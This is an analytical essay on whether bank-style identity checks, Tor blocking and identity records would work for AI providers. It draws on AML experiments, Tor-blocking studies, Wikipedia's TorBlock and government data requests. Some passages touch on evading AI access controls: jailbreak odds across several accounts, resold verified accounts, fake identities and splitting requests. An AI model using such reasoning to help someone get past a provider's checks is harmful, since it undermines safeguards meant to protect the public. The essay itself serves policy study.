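American KYC rules grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers' accounts and report large cash transactions. Congress kept adding duties (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). In 1986 it made money laundering, or disguising where criminal money came from, a crime. After September 11, 2001, it made banks investigate their customers more thoroughly and look for money going to terrorists as well as money from drugs.

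A bank now does roughly the following:

1. It identifies the customer from a document. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it.
2. It compares these names with sanctions lists, which name the people and organizations it must not serve.
3. It rates the customer's risk. A schoolteacher with one salary rates low. A minister's brother with companies in three countries rates high, and the bank asks him where his money comes from.
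4. It monitors the account for payments that do not fit the customer's usual business.
5. It sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and may not tell the customer.

The passport matters mainly in the first two steps. After that, the bank relies on watching what the customer does.

US institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap, and 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Officials at hundreds of agencies can search these reports, and ran almost 64 million searches of FinCEN's data that year. The growth in reports may mean that banks detect more crime, or that they report anything doubtful to protect themselves. Judge and Kashyap could not tell which from the available data.

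### An experiment with invented customers

A criminal can avoid opening a bank account in his own name by having a company open it. Shell companies have no real business, but they can own property and hold bank accounts. If nobody has recorded who controls such a company, police who trace money to it learn only the company's name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international rules on money laundering, therefore wants countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

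To find out whether these firms do so, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. Most of the emails also asked which identity documents the firm needed.

The consultants differed in how suspicious they looked. The low-risk group came from countries such as Sweden and New Zealand. A second group came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third group were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile that international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Findley and colleagues assigned the emails to firms at random, so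 any systematic difference in the replies must be due to differences between the emails.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and 22% asked for no identification at all. One firm offered to register the suspected terrorist financier's company anonymously for an extra $25.

The table shows how firms outside the United States, plus a few American ones, responded to four of the profiles. The percentages are shares of all emails sent.

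| Customer | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Firms were somewhat warier of the possible terrorist, but they offered the possibly corrupt official an untraceable company about as often as they offered one to the low-risk Swede. They seem to have mostly ignored the corruption risk. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the low-risk customer for certified ID and 33% asked the corruption-risk customer. Findley and colleagues argue that the corruption risk made firms less careful, because fewer of them asked for certified documents, but most of that drop comes from firms that did not reply.

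Some firms might have screened out suspicious customers by not answering. To check this, Findley and colleagues sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too.

Firms in rich countries were the worst at checking identity. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, on average, before one offered him a company without ID, but fewer than 8 in developed countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Those places had come under heavy international pressure to tighten their rules, while the United States did not license the firms that set up companies. When the email mentioned that the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), enforced disclosure, American firms' offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails.

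*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, which found that a decade of stricter rules had not made untraceable companies noticeably harder to get. Offers without ID rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The small increase in offers may mean nothing, because refusals also rose and the two rounds covered different sets of firms.

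These experiments tested whether firms asked for ID, but not whether criminals gave up, which is harder to measure. They also tested company agents rather than banks, which regulators supervise more closely. They are still relevant to AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic accept registration papers when verifying organizations, and OpenAI reserves its most permissive hacking help for organizations. Registration papers show that a company exists, but its real owner may be someone else. Britain's public register of owners, which did not require proof, once listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". AI companies need to check much more than a certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic does when it requires background checks for its second tier.

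### How much criminal money the checks catch

The best-known criticism of the anti-money-laundering system comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which estimates that the system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of some $3 trillion in criminal money, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

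Pol warned that the data were "poorly validated" and that the findings could not be definitive. Governments know roughly how much they seize, but they can only estimate how much criminals earn. In one European Union report, covered in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, seizures came to 4.4% of criminal income on the lowest estimate of that income (€92 billion) and 2.2% on the highest (€188 billion). Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2% and a 2016 estimate of 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency. A newer EU working paper puts organised crime's annual income at €139 billion or more and the share confiscated at under 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* (2026). On all of these estimates, criminals keep more than 95% of the money.

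Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how well the checks work. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred nearly all laundering would leave little to seize. A useless system might still seize large sums because so much dirty money was moving.

Defenders of bank checks say they raise the cost of crime even when nobody confiscates any money. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) gives the example of Dutch brokers who sent drug money to Colombia as cash. A typical shipment was €300,000, hidden in a courier's suitcase. The broker paid about 3% to swap small notes for €500 notes and another 2 to 3% to the courier, on top of air fares and losses to customs. In total, this cost 10 to 15% of the money, against perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer.

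The example comes from six operations that the police caught, and other traffickers may have found cheaper routes. Cocaine is also profitable enough to absorb a 15% cost. That cost probably drives out some marginal traffickers, but it did not stop these six operations from moving money for years.

A second defence is that the reports help investigators. The IRS (2026) says that almost 89% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a bank filing connected with the main suspect. This is weak evidence that the filings helped, because institutions also file more than 21 million reports of large cash transactions a year, so many owners of restaurants and car dealerships must have one too. The 11.7% of investigations that began with a filing are better evidence, since in those cases the report may have exposed a crime that investigators would otherwise have missed.

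The reports seem to help less when little money changes hands, as may be the case with a terrorist attack or a harmful request to an AI model. FinCEN says the reports are linked to nearly half of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime, but to only about 15% of those into international terrorism.

Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the FATF's review schedule to measure the effect on crime itself. The FATF reviews each country about once a decade, in an order it largely fixes in advance, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years after a review. Fracassi and colleagues could therefore compare countries under review with countries that were not, with little risk that a crime wave had prompted the review.

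Reviews led countries to detect 31% more money-laundering cases, but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. Crime statistics are poor and four years is short, so the study may have missed an effect. Stricter rules may also uncover more crime while deterring some, and the two would cancel out in the figures. Even so, this is the best available test of whether the checks reduce the crimes that produce the laundered money.

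Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of what it could do. The US government has come to a similar view. When FinCEN (2026) proposed a reform in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had made banks judge themselves by how much paperwork they produced rather than by how well they kept criminals out.

### What the checks cost innocent customers

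A bank may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a small charity that works in a war zone. If some of the charity's money reaches a terrorist group, the bank could face a fine of many millions. Investigating the charity properly also costs money, so the cheapest choice is often to close its account and those of similar customers, a practice bankers call de-risking.

In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis in Britain sent to their families. Barclays was judging a whole line of business, so it did not need to suspect any particular Somali family of a crime.

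AI companies could easily do the same. If a provider fears a scandal over Russian hackers and finds it hard to tell them from exiled journalists, it loses little by turning away everyone with a Russian passport.

Stricter checks can also hurt people who are not customers. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where criminals withdrew deposits after the government tightened enforcement, and banks then lent less to unrelated businesses. In their own study, they find that a country's foreign trade falls by almost 4% after a FATF review, although foreign investment rises by about 8%.

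The checks can also give a government power over its opponents. Ted Hui, a former pro-democracy legislator in Hong Kong, announced in December 2020 that he was going into exile. He then found that HSBC and other banks had frozen accounts belonging to him and his family. Hong Kong police said they were investigating suspected money laundering linked to a crowdfunding campaign. The next month HSBC's chief executive, Noel Quinn, told a committee of the British parliament that the bank had to comply with the police.

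The identity checks worked in this case. HSBC could tell which accounts to freeze because it knew who owned them, and Hong Kong's money-laundering law gave the police a respectable reason to request the freeze. An AI provider with staff or an office in a repressive country could face the same demand for a dissident's account.

Such systems also tend to grow. Judge and Kashyap call the history of these systems largely "a one-way ratchet", in which Congress kept adding aims and kinds of business. Inflation has also expanded the system without any new decision. Congress set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1970 and has never raised it, so it now covers far more ordinary transactions. An identity check for dangerous AI capabilities could spread in the same way. If a provider fixed the limit at the level of today's best hacking models, cheap everyday models might pass it within a few years,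 and all their users would then have to prove their identity.

Judge and Kashyap think that catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and letting everyone use a bank will eventually conflict. But they think the current system is so inefficient that governments could improve it a good deal before having to choose between these goals.

### Which AI misusers would give up

An identity check works best against people who act on impulse. A teenager who wants to break into his school's computers, or a man who wants software to track his former girlfriend, may stop when a website asks for his passport, because the check takes time and gives the provider his name. Some will borrow a parent's account or try a weaker model, but others will lose interest.

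People with something to lose also respond to the fear of exposure. In 2009 the IRS offered lower penalties to Americans who disclosed secret foreign accounts. More than 100,000 eventually came forward under this and related programs and paid over $11 billion, according to Judge and Kashyap. Most presumably had homes and careers and were within the government's reach. A security consultant tempted to attack a rival is in much the same position.

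Whether an identity check stops people who misuse AI for profit depends mostly on how much it costs to get past it. Suppose a false or borrowed identity that passes the check costs $50. A spammer who earns $20 from each account before the provider closes it will give up. For a criminal who hopes to extort $100,000 from a hospital, the expense is trivial. On the simplified jailbreak figures used earlier, ten accounts with three attempts each gave a 93% chance of at least one harmful answer. Those ten accounts would cost the criminal $500.

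The check therefore stops poor and unambitious criminals more reliably than rich ones. Money-laundering law has had a similar bias. Judge and Kashyap cite work by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar showing that prosecutors in the 1990s often used the law to lengthen the sentences of low-level drug offenders.

Qian (2026) reports that a resale market also gives people in blocked countries access to verified accounts, often for less than the official price. The Dutch traffickers paid heavily to avoid the banks, but these buyers may save money by avoiding the provider's rules. Anthropic still checks only some of its users, so wider checks might raise the price, but it would have to rise a lot to deter a criminal who expects to make thousands.

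States are the hardest to stop because they can issue genuine passports. Organised criminals can pay someone with a clean record to apply on their behalf, or use a stolen account. Identity checks may still slow such groups down and give investigators a name to start from, even if the name belongs to someone who sold or lost the account.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected money laundering and terrorism. Investigators can also use FinCEN to ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold an account for a suspect. In fiscal 2025 they asked about 6,883 suspects and got 64,259 positive answers.

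A hacker whom Anthropic bans can try OpenAI the same afternoon. Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law might limit what cloud companies can share about such customers because the companies are competitors, as AI providers are. Without sharing, an AI identity check is weaker than a bank's, though perhaps not by much, since only about 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mention information from another bank. The lack of sharing also protects journalists, because a mistaken ban by one provider does not shut them out of the others.

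Banks also face large fines. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act, regulators hardly enforced its reporting rules and banks largely ignored them, as Egan and Heim recount. Reporting rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed penalties of more than $1.3 billion in three cases. AI companies mostly check identity under their own policies, so a careless check is unlikely to lead to a fine. They may therefore check less thoroughly than banks, but they also have less reason to drop whole groups of customers.

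Investigators can trace money for years because a launderer has to move it, store it and eventually spend it, and each transfer can create records at two institutions. The authorities can sometimes recover it too. In fiscal 2025 victims of online fraud reported $362.6 million in losses to a FinCEN program that traces stolen funds. Its partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million before the end of the year.

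Nobody can take back an AI model's answer once the user has read it, and one answer may be all the user needs. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each suspicious act, independently of the others. A money launderer who makes 50 transfers has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of escaping detection. Someone who needs a single answer about a dangerous virus has a 95% chance, and may have finished before anyone reviews the account.

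The comparison with banks fits better when misuse takes many requests. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered needed a great many, which gave the company many chances to notice it. When misuse takes only one answer, monitoring the account afterwards, the part of KYC that banks depend on most, comes too late. The provider then has to rely on the model's refusal or on a check before access.

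AI providers have a large advantage over banks because they can read the request. A bank that sees $9,000 move from one company to another has to guess what the payment is for, and the customer's identity is one of its few clues. An AI provider can see that a user wants to unmask the members of a messaging group, and can refuse before any harm is done. A skilled user can hide his purpose, but some users don't try, like the officer who told Claude that he worked for the Chinese state.

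## How much abuse comes through anonymity networks, and what blocking them does

An AI provider that does not know a user's name can still judge her by her IP address. Websites have long done this to Tor users, and Wikipedia has tried to stop them from editing since at least 2005. Their experience suggests that Tor carries more than its share of attacks, but that blocking the whole network shuts out many people who behave much like other newcomers.

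### Why one abuser spoils an address for everyone

Tor users whose traffic leaves through the same exit relay reach a website from the same IP address. If one of them tries ten thousand stolen passwords, the website may block that address, which also blocks a reporter using the same relay.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, explained in *The Trouble with Tor* (2016) that the company gives every IP address a threat score, but can overlook a bad score if the visitor's browser has behaved well on other sites. The Tor Browser deliberately prevents anyone from tracking it between sites, so it cannot build up a good record. Cloudflare can then judge the visitor only by the reputation of the address and the content of the request.

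Prince wrote that 94% of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were "per se malicious". He meant automated requests designed to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as comment spam, fake ad clicks and scans for software flaws. Far more of those customers had manually blocked Tor addresses than had manually allowed them. As a compromise, Cloudflare let customers on its self-service plans make Tor visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, but did not let them block those visitors outright.

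The Tor Project replied within days in *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, calling the figure unlikely and asking how Cloudflare had calculated it. It suspected that Cloudflare counted all traffic from an address as malicious if that address had ever sent spam. It also cited research in which a Tor address typically took 30 days to get a bad reputation and then kept it for the rest of the study. Some users in poorer countries pay for internet access by the minute, so they were paying for the time they spent solving CAPTCHAs.

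Cloudflare sells protection from attacks and the Tor Project defends its network, so neither was neutral. *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2017) collected figures from other security companies, and these vary widely. Distil Networks classed 48% of Tor requests as malicious, compared with 38% of other requests. Akamai found that a request from Tor was 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere. Imperva's figure for attacks from Tor fell from 48.5% to 6.8% when it left out well-known attack programs, which a website can recognise without looking at the address. The figures evidently depend heavily on what each company counts as an attack.

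### Requests and people

Prince's 94% is a share of requests, so even if it was right, the share of Tor users who were attackers could have been much smaller. Suppose one malicious bot sends a website 9,400 requests through Tor while 600 people send one harmless request each. Then 94% of the 10,000 requests are malicious, but 600 of the 601 users, or 99.8%, are harmless.

Prince's figure of 94% malicious requests doesn't determine what share of users are abusers, because that depends on how many more requests each abuser sends than an ordinary user does. If abusers send 10 times as many, 61% of users are abusers. If they send 100 times as many, the share is about 14%, and at 1,000 times as many it is about 1.5%.

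A website has to handle every request, so the share of malicious requests is a fair measure of its burden. Estimating how many innocent people a block would shut out requires data on users, which is scarcer. Akamai found that visitors from Tor who clicked on advertisements were about as likely to buy something as other visitors, which suggests that many of them were ordinary customers. The security company Sqreen claimed that a Tor user was six to eight times as likely to attack a site as other users. If one ordinary visitor in 1,000 were an attacker (an invented figure), six to eight Tor users in 1,000 would be, and more than 99% would still be harmless.

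### How many websites treat Tor users worse

In 2016 Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, in *Do You See What I See?*, made the first systematic count of the internet addresses and websites that block Tor. They tried to contact nearly every IPv4 address, both through Tor exit relays and from ordinary computers. They repeated the scans and compared the results, because a connection can also fail when a packet is lost or a server is off at night. At least 1.3 million addresses accepted ordinary connections but refused those from Tor. They also loaded the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every exit relay, and 3.67% of those sites blocked Tor users.

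Some of these sites had chosen to block Tor. Others used automatic systems that reacted to abuse from a particular relay and affected everyone else using it. A separate comparison, Tor Project's *Who's blocking Tor users?* (2015), shows the same mixture. About 7% of requests failed through Tor but succeeded without it. Craigslist and Yelp blocked Tor almost entirely, while sites behind Cloudflare blocked it only some of the time.

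Khattak and colleagues used a simple program that fetched only home pages and missed much of the blocking. Singh and colleagues controlled a real Firefox browser, compared screenshots taken with and without Tor, and counted CAPTCHAs as well as refusals. The 500 most popular sites treated 20% of front-page loads through Tor worse than loads without it. On the 62 sites where their program could also log in, the rate rose from 17% on the front page to almost 25% after a login attempt. The login figure matters most for a service such as Claude, which requires an account.

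They also examined blacklists, the lists of suspicious addresses that websites buy or share. In February 2017, 88% of Tor exit relays were on at least one blacklist that adds addresses in response to abuse, compared with 69% of the free servers of HideMyAss (a commercial VPN), about 10% of those of VPNGate (a free service), and 0.3% of addresses at a large American university. A VPN user is therefore less likely to be blocked than a Tor user, but she has to trust the VPN company. Websites that block Tor push people like the reporter towards this weaker protection.

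Some blacklists add Tor relays before anyone has used them for abuse. Singh and colleagues set up ten exit relays on addresses that were on no blacklist. Within three hours of the launch, one widely used list included all ten, so the relays' users bore the consequences of what earlier Tor users had done elsewhere.

### What people complain about

People who suffer an attack through Tor can look up the exit relay's address and email its operator. Singh and colleagues obtained about three million of these emails, sent since 2010. More than 99% alleged copyright infringement, mostly through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and over a million came from a single email address.

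Of the other 8,370 complaints, about 38% concerned attempts to overload or disrupt a network, 26% attempts to break in, 14% automated scanning, 9% spam and only about 1% harassment. Singh and colleagues therefore count nearly 90% of them as large-scale abuse, which a website can often limit by slowing down any visitor who sends too many requests.

The ten new relays drew 5.55 complaints a day while serving about 3,050 people at a time, or 182 complaints a day per 100,000 users. Three older groups of relays had much lower rates, between 0.3 and 16 per 100,000. These figures understate the abuse, because one complaint may describe thousands of login attempts and many victims never complain. Still, Singh and colleagues think blocking by a fifth of the top sites may be excessive.

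They do not expect address blocking to work well in the long run, even against people who do not use Tor. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so more and more unrelated people share them. IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that an abuser can change addresses at will. Cloudflare has since partly solved the problem for Tor with the Cloudflare Onion Service, which lets people with recent versions of the Tor Browser reach its customers' sites without a CAPTCHA. It also lets Cloudflare limit malicious traffic more precisely than it could by exit address.

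### Harmful use in free and unfree countries

Tor also hosts websites, called onion services or hidden services, that people can reach only through the network. Some of them sell drugs or distribute images of child abuse. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson used visits to onion services as a rough measure of harmful use in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020). They collected data at Tor's entry relays, where a user's country is visible, and grouped countries by political freedom, as rated by the American organization Freedom House.

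In an average country on an average day, 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in free countries, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in unfree ones. Jardine and colleagues concluded that Tor's likely harms are concentrated in free countries, while people under repressive governments mostly use it to reach the ordinary web.

The Tor Project's executive director, Isabela Bagueros, objected that the study treated all onion sites as illicit and everything else as legitimate, according to ScienceAlert's *Only a small fraction of the dark web*. Facebook, for example, runs an onion service for people who cannot safely reach its normal site. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner accepted that some onion sites are harmless but argued that most traffic to onion sites is bad for society.

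Some evidence supports Lindner's view. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey in which 17.6% of 1,171 onion services shared child abuse material, and another study in which such sites drew the most visits. A newer survey, described in UC3M's *Spanish researchers conduct the largest-ever survey of the tor network* (2026), also found sites linked to child abuse material, fraud and cybercrime. If onion services are mostly harmful, counting every visitor to them as a bad user exaggerates the problem only modestly.

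A more serious problem is that the measure leaves out abuse that matters to anyone deciding whether to block Tor. It counts someone who uses Tor to scan a hospital's ordinary website for flaws as a legitimate user, although Cloudflare's customers complain about this kind of scanning. It would also count a person who asks a chatbot for help with a virus as legitimate. The visitors whom Jardine and colleagues classed as harmful were going to onion sites, so an ordinary website that blocks Tor does not stop them. Even a Lawfare article that questions whether hidden services are worth the harm they do to society calls the Tor Browser "an important anonymity service for individuals".

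The difference between free and unfree countries is also only three percentage points. The averages seem to give every country equal weight, and Lindner notes that small, free countries such as New Zealand and Liechtenstein had unusually high shares. But the pattern holds among the countries with the most Tor users. In 2019, the year the data covers, the overwhelming majority of Tor users in Iran, Russia and China went to the ordinary web.

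### Blocked at both ends

A Tor user in Iran or Russia may have to get past two separate blocks. Her government may block Tor's public entry relays, so she enters through an unlisted bridge. As Khattak and colleagues point out, the bridge doesn't change how her traffic leaves Tor. It still goes through a public exit relay, and the website she wants may refuse it. *"Do you see what I see?" ask Tor users*, on Bentham's Gaze, calls this second kind publisher-side blocking, because the request reaches the publisher and the publisher declines to answer.

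A VPN can fail in the same two places. When a government shuts down the internet, neither Tor nor a VPN helps, because both need a connection, and people have to use apps that work without one, such as Bitchat. Tor and VPNs are useful in the more common case where the government leaves the internet running but censors and watches it. In that case, a website that blocks them adds to the government's censorship, whether or not it means to.

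### What Wikipedia kept out

Anyone can edit Wikipedia without an account, which makes it easy to vandalise. Since 2008 it has used a program called TorBlock to stop edits from Tor, but for years the program missed some relays. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), Tran, Hill and colleagues used these failures to see what the block was keeping out. They matched the addresses and times of edits with Tor's records and found 11,363 edits to the English Wikipedia made through Tor between 2007 and March 2018.

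Wikipedia as a whole received that many edits in under two hours at its 2019 rate of 1.8 a second. Its volunteers and bots nevertheless banned Tor addresses 45,130 times. They cited vandalism in fewer than 2% of these bans, and about nine in ten of the bans were on addresses that no one had ever edited from.

Tran and colleagues compared the Tor edits with equal numbers of edits that three other groups made in the same months. They counted how many edits other people reversed and measured how much of each edit survived the next seven revisions. They also had people who didn't know which group each edit came from judge a sample.

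| | Tor users | Other people without accounts | First edit from an account | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits that others reversed (to 2013) | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| Edits that raters judged not damaging | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 92.7% |
| Average words or pieces of markup that survived (to 2013) | 547 | 282 | 456 | 836 |

Other editors reversed Tor users' work more often, but the raters found it about as good as other newcomers' work. Prejudice may explain a little of the gap, since 7.6% of the reversals with a stated reason mentioned something connected with using Tor, such as a proxy or a ban. The average for surviving text is less reliable than the ratings, because a few very large contributions raise it.

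A bigger reason for the gap is that Tor users often reversed other people's edits, and fewer than a third of those reversals stood. Excluding reversals, other editors kept 63.8% of Tor users' contributions and 64.7% of first-time account holders'. Wikipedia bars anyone from making more than three reversals on a page within 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear violations of this rule through Tor, and 102 possible ones when they allowed for people switching relays. They found 13 in the three other groups combined.

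The Tor users were not much worse than other newcomers at writing encyclopedia articles, but some of them used Tor to escape a limit that works only if Wikipedia can recognise the same person twice. This result should worry AI providers most, because a ban on a chatbot user also depends on recognising that person when they return.

*A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) sorted Tor users' activity on Wikipedia into seven broad groups. Much of it followed Wikipedia's norms. The study also found that lack of trust itself promoted disorder in some places, so some of the bad behaviour may be a response to the block.

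The people who got past the block may not be typical of those who would edit if Wikipedia allowed Tor. Many ordinary users gave up when they saw that Tor was blocked, while those who kept trying new relays may have been committed activists or banned editors with a grudge. The sample's edits could therefore be better or worse than those Tor users would make if they were allowed to edit. After TorBlock began to work properly in late 2013, edits through Tor almost stopped. Nobody has shown how much vandalism this prevented, since a vandal can also edit from a café or a phone.

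### Who gets an exemption

Wikipedia can exempt individual editors from the block through a permission called IP block exemption. Editors need an account and must explain why they cannot edit normally, for instance because they live behind a national firewall. Authorized volunteers grant the exemption sparingly for Tor and other proxies, mostly to people who already have a record of useful edits. That record can be under a pseudonym, and editors do not have to show identity documents.

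An established Wikipedia editor who moves to China has a good chance of being allowed to edit through Tor. Someone who needs Tor from her first edit is in a much worse position, because she has to build an editing record without its protection before she may use it. If she makes those early edits from home, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, holds her real IP address for a short time, although it never publishes it.

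Outsiders cannot tell how well exempted editors behave, because Wikipedia does not reveal the IP addresses of logged-in users. Tran and colleagues could therefore study only Tor users without accounts. Community Data Science Collective's *Tor users* argues that a "pathway to legitimacy" for Tor users might bring Wikipedia more benefit than harm, though the researchers do not know how many people would take it.

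### What carries over to AI models

Most of the abuse that websites see through Tor depends on sending many requests cheaply, but an AI provider can charge for each request. At a hypothetical price of one cent, the bot with 9,400 requests would pay $94, and the provider would have to worry about it only if the card was stolen or the requests were harmful. If the provider offered free use without an account, bots would come for the free answers, each of which uses computing power that the provider must pay for, and it would have little except the IP address to limit them by. The provider therefore has a good reason to restrict free use through Tor, but a weaker one to refuse a paying customer.

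An account also gives the provider a record of behaviour that does not depend on the address, which Prince lacked. If someone has used an account to translate documents for six months, the provider learns little about whether they are dangerous from their use of Tor. The address is more useful when the account was opened an hour ago, because the provider has few other clues. Wikipedia's exemption relies on the same distinction between accounts with a record and new ones.

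Harm from a model usually comes from the content of an answer rather than the number of requests. A website can slow down a visitor who tries 10,000 passwords, but a person who wants one answer about a dangerous virus does not need to send many requests. It is less reassuring here that 600 of 601 users are harmless, because the other one may need to succeed only once. But blocking Tor is also a poor defence against that person, who can use a café's connection or a friend's phone to get an address the provider does not distrust.

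Copying a model is more like typical website abuse, because it takes millions of requests. But Anthropic traced those copying Claude by linking their accounts, and blocking Tor does not stop accounts that connect from ordinary addresses.

AI providers can also learn more from a request than most websites can. To a website, a login with a stolen password looks the same as a login by the account's owner. But someone who asks a model to write password-stealing software has to describe at least part of what they want. The provider can refuse that request and still translate a memo for another Tor user. This works less well against people who split a project across several requests, but if they keep using the same account, the provider can link those requests even when every connection comes through Tor.

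Blocking Tor would hurt a somewhat different group of people on AI services than on Wikipedia. Anthropic excludes users in Iran and Russia whether or not it blocks Tor. The people most clearly hurt would be those in countries that a provider serves but whose governments jail journalists, such as Azerbaijan, which OpenAI serves. A reporter there is an eligible customer with a strong reason to hide her activity from her ISP.

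There seem to be no public figures on how much misuse of AI models comes through Tor, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a clear published rule on Tor access. Companies that block Tor cannot observe how its users would behave, just as Wikipedia could not until its block failed. A provider could get better evidence by admitting new accounts through a random tenth of Tor's exit relays, with only the standard safeguards and prices. It could then compare the share of these accounts that make seriously harmful requests with the share among new accounts from ordinary addresses. It should count accounts as well as requests, so that one busy bot does not skew the result.

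## What happens to identity records and to people who cannot supply them

A provider that learns little from a user's IP address may ask for her passport. A government can then demand the record, an employee can sell it, a thief can steal it, or the company can use it for a new purpose. All of these have happened to users of other internet services. The identity check also shuts out people who don't have an acceptable document.

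### How Yahoo's records helped convict a journalist

In April 2004 Shi Tao, an editor at a newspaper in the Chinese city of Changsha, learned how the authorities wanted journalists to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. That night he used a Yahoo account to email notes on the instructions to an organization in New York. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets.

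The verdict cited customer information from Yahoo, according to *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005) by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. The information linked an IP address used at 11:32 p.m. on April 20 to a telephone number and the address of Shi's newspaper. It did not include a passport or even his name, but the police could easily find out who worked at the newspaper.

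Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang said the company had to obey local law and would not put its employees at risk. "We don't know what they want that information for," he added. A congressional panel later found that a Yahoo executive had wrongly told Congress the company did not know the reason for the request.

Privacy law gave Shi no remedy in Hong Kong, where the parent company of Yahoo's Chinese business was based. According to Out-Law's *Hong Kong clears Yahoo! of privacy breach over jailed journalist*, the city's privacy commissioner decided that an IP address alone is not personal data, because it identifies a computer rather than a person. He also found that Yahoo's Hong Kong company had no control over the disclosure, because Chinese law required it. Yahoo withheld details of its Chinese operation from the commissioner, claiming they were state secrets.

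An AI provider without staff in a reporter's country can more easily refuse her government's request for identity records, because the police there have no employee to arrest. Her government might still persuade American authorities to help.

### What governments ask of AI companies

Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in eighteen months. The figures below come from the companies' own reports and leave out secret US national security requests, which the companies are allowed to disclose only in broad ranges.

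| Requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Anthropic provided data in 7 of the 20 non-content cases and in both content cases. OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million users, or roughly one user in two million. OpenAI granted only one of the ten emergency requests, which do not require a court order.

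The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a leak or legal demand would expose 0.5% of the at-risk users who complied with a passport check. At the late-2025 rate, legal demands would affect about 0.001% of all users over ten years. Legal demands alone would expose 0.5% of these at-risk users only if they faced about 500 times the average risk. This is conceivable for someone a ministry is actively pursuing, but the companies publish nothing that would confirm it.

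Investigators can sometimes get data from an account without first knowing whose it is. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Pfefferkorn (2025) describes the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. The suspected administrator of several child-abuse sites told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts and shared some of the answers. Investigators used this text to get a warrant for the account behind it, and OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet of data.

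Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was narrow enough, because it concerned one suspect and two long, distinctive answers. But she expects broader requests, such as one to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain subject. Google received so many similar demands to identify everyone who had been in a particular place that it stopped storing Android users' location history.

A ministry looking for the reporter's source could use the same method. It already has the leaked memo, so it could ask which account uploaded it. OpenAI requires that a request identify the account unambiguously, but a page of unpublished text might well be enough.

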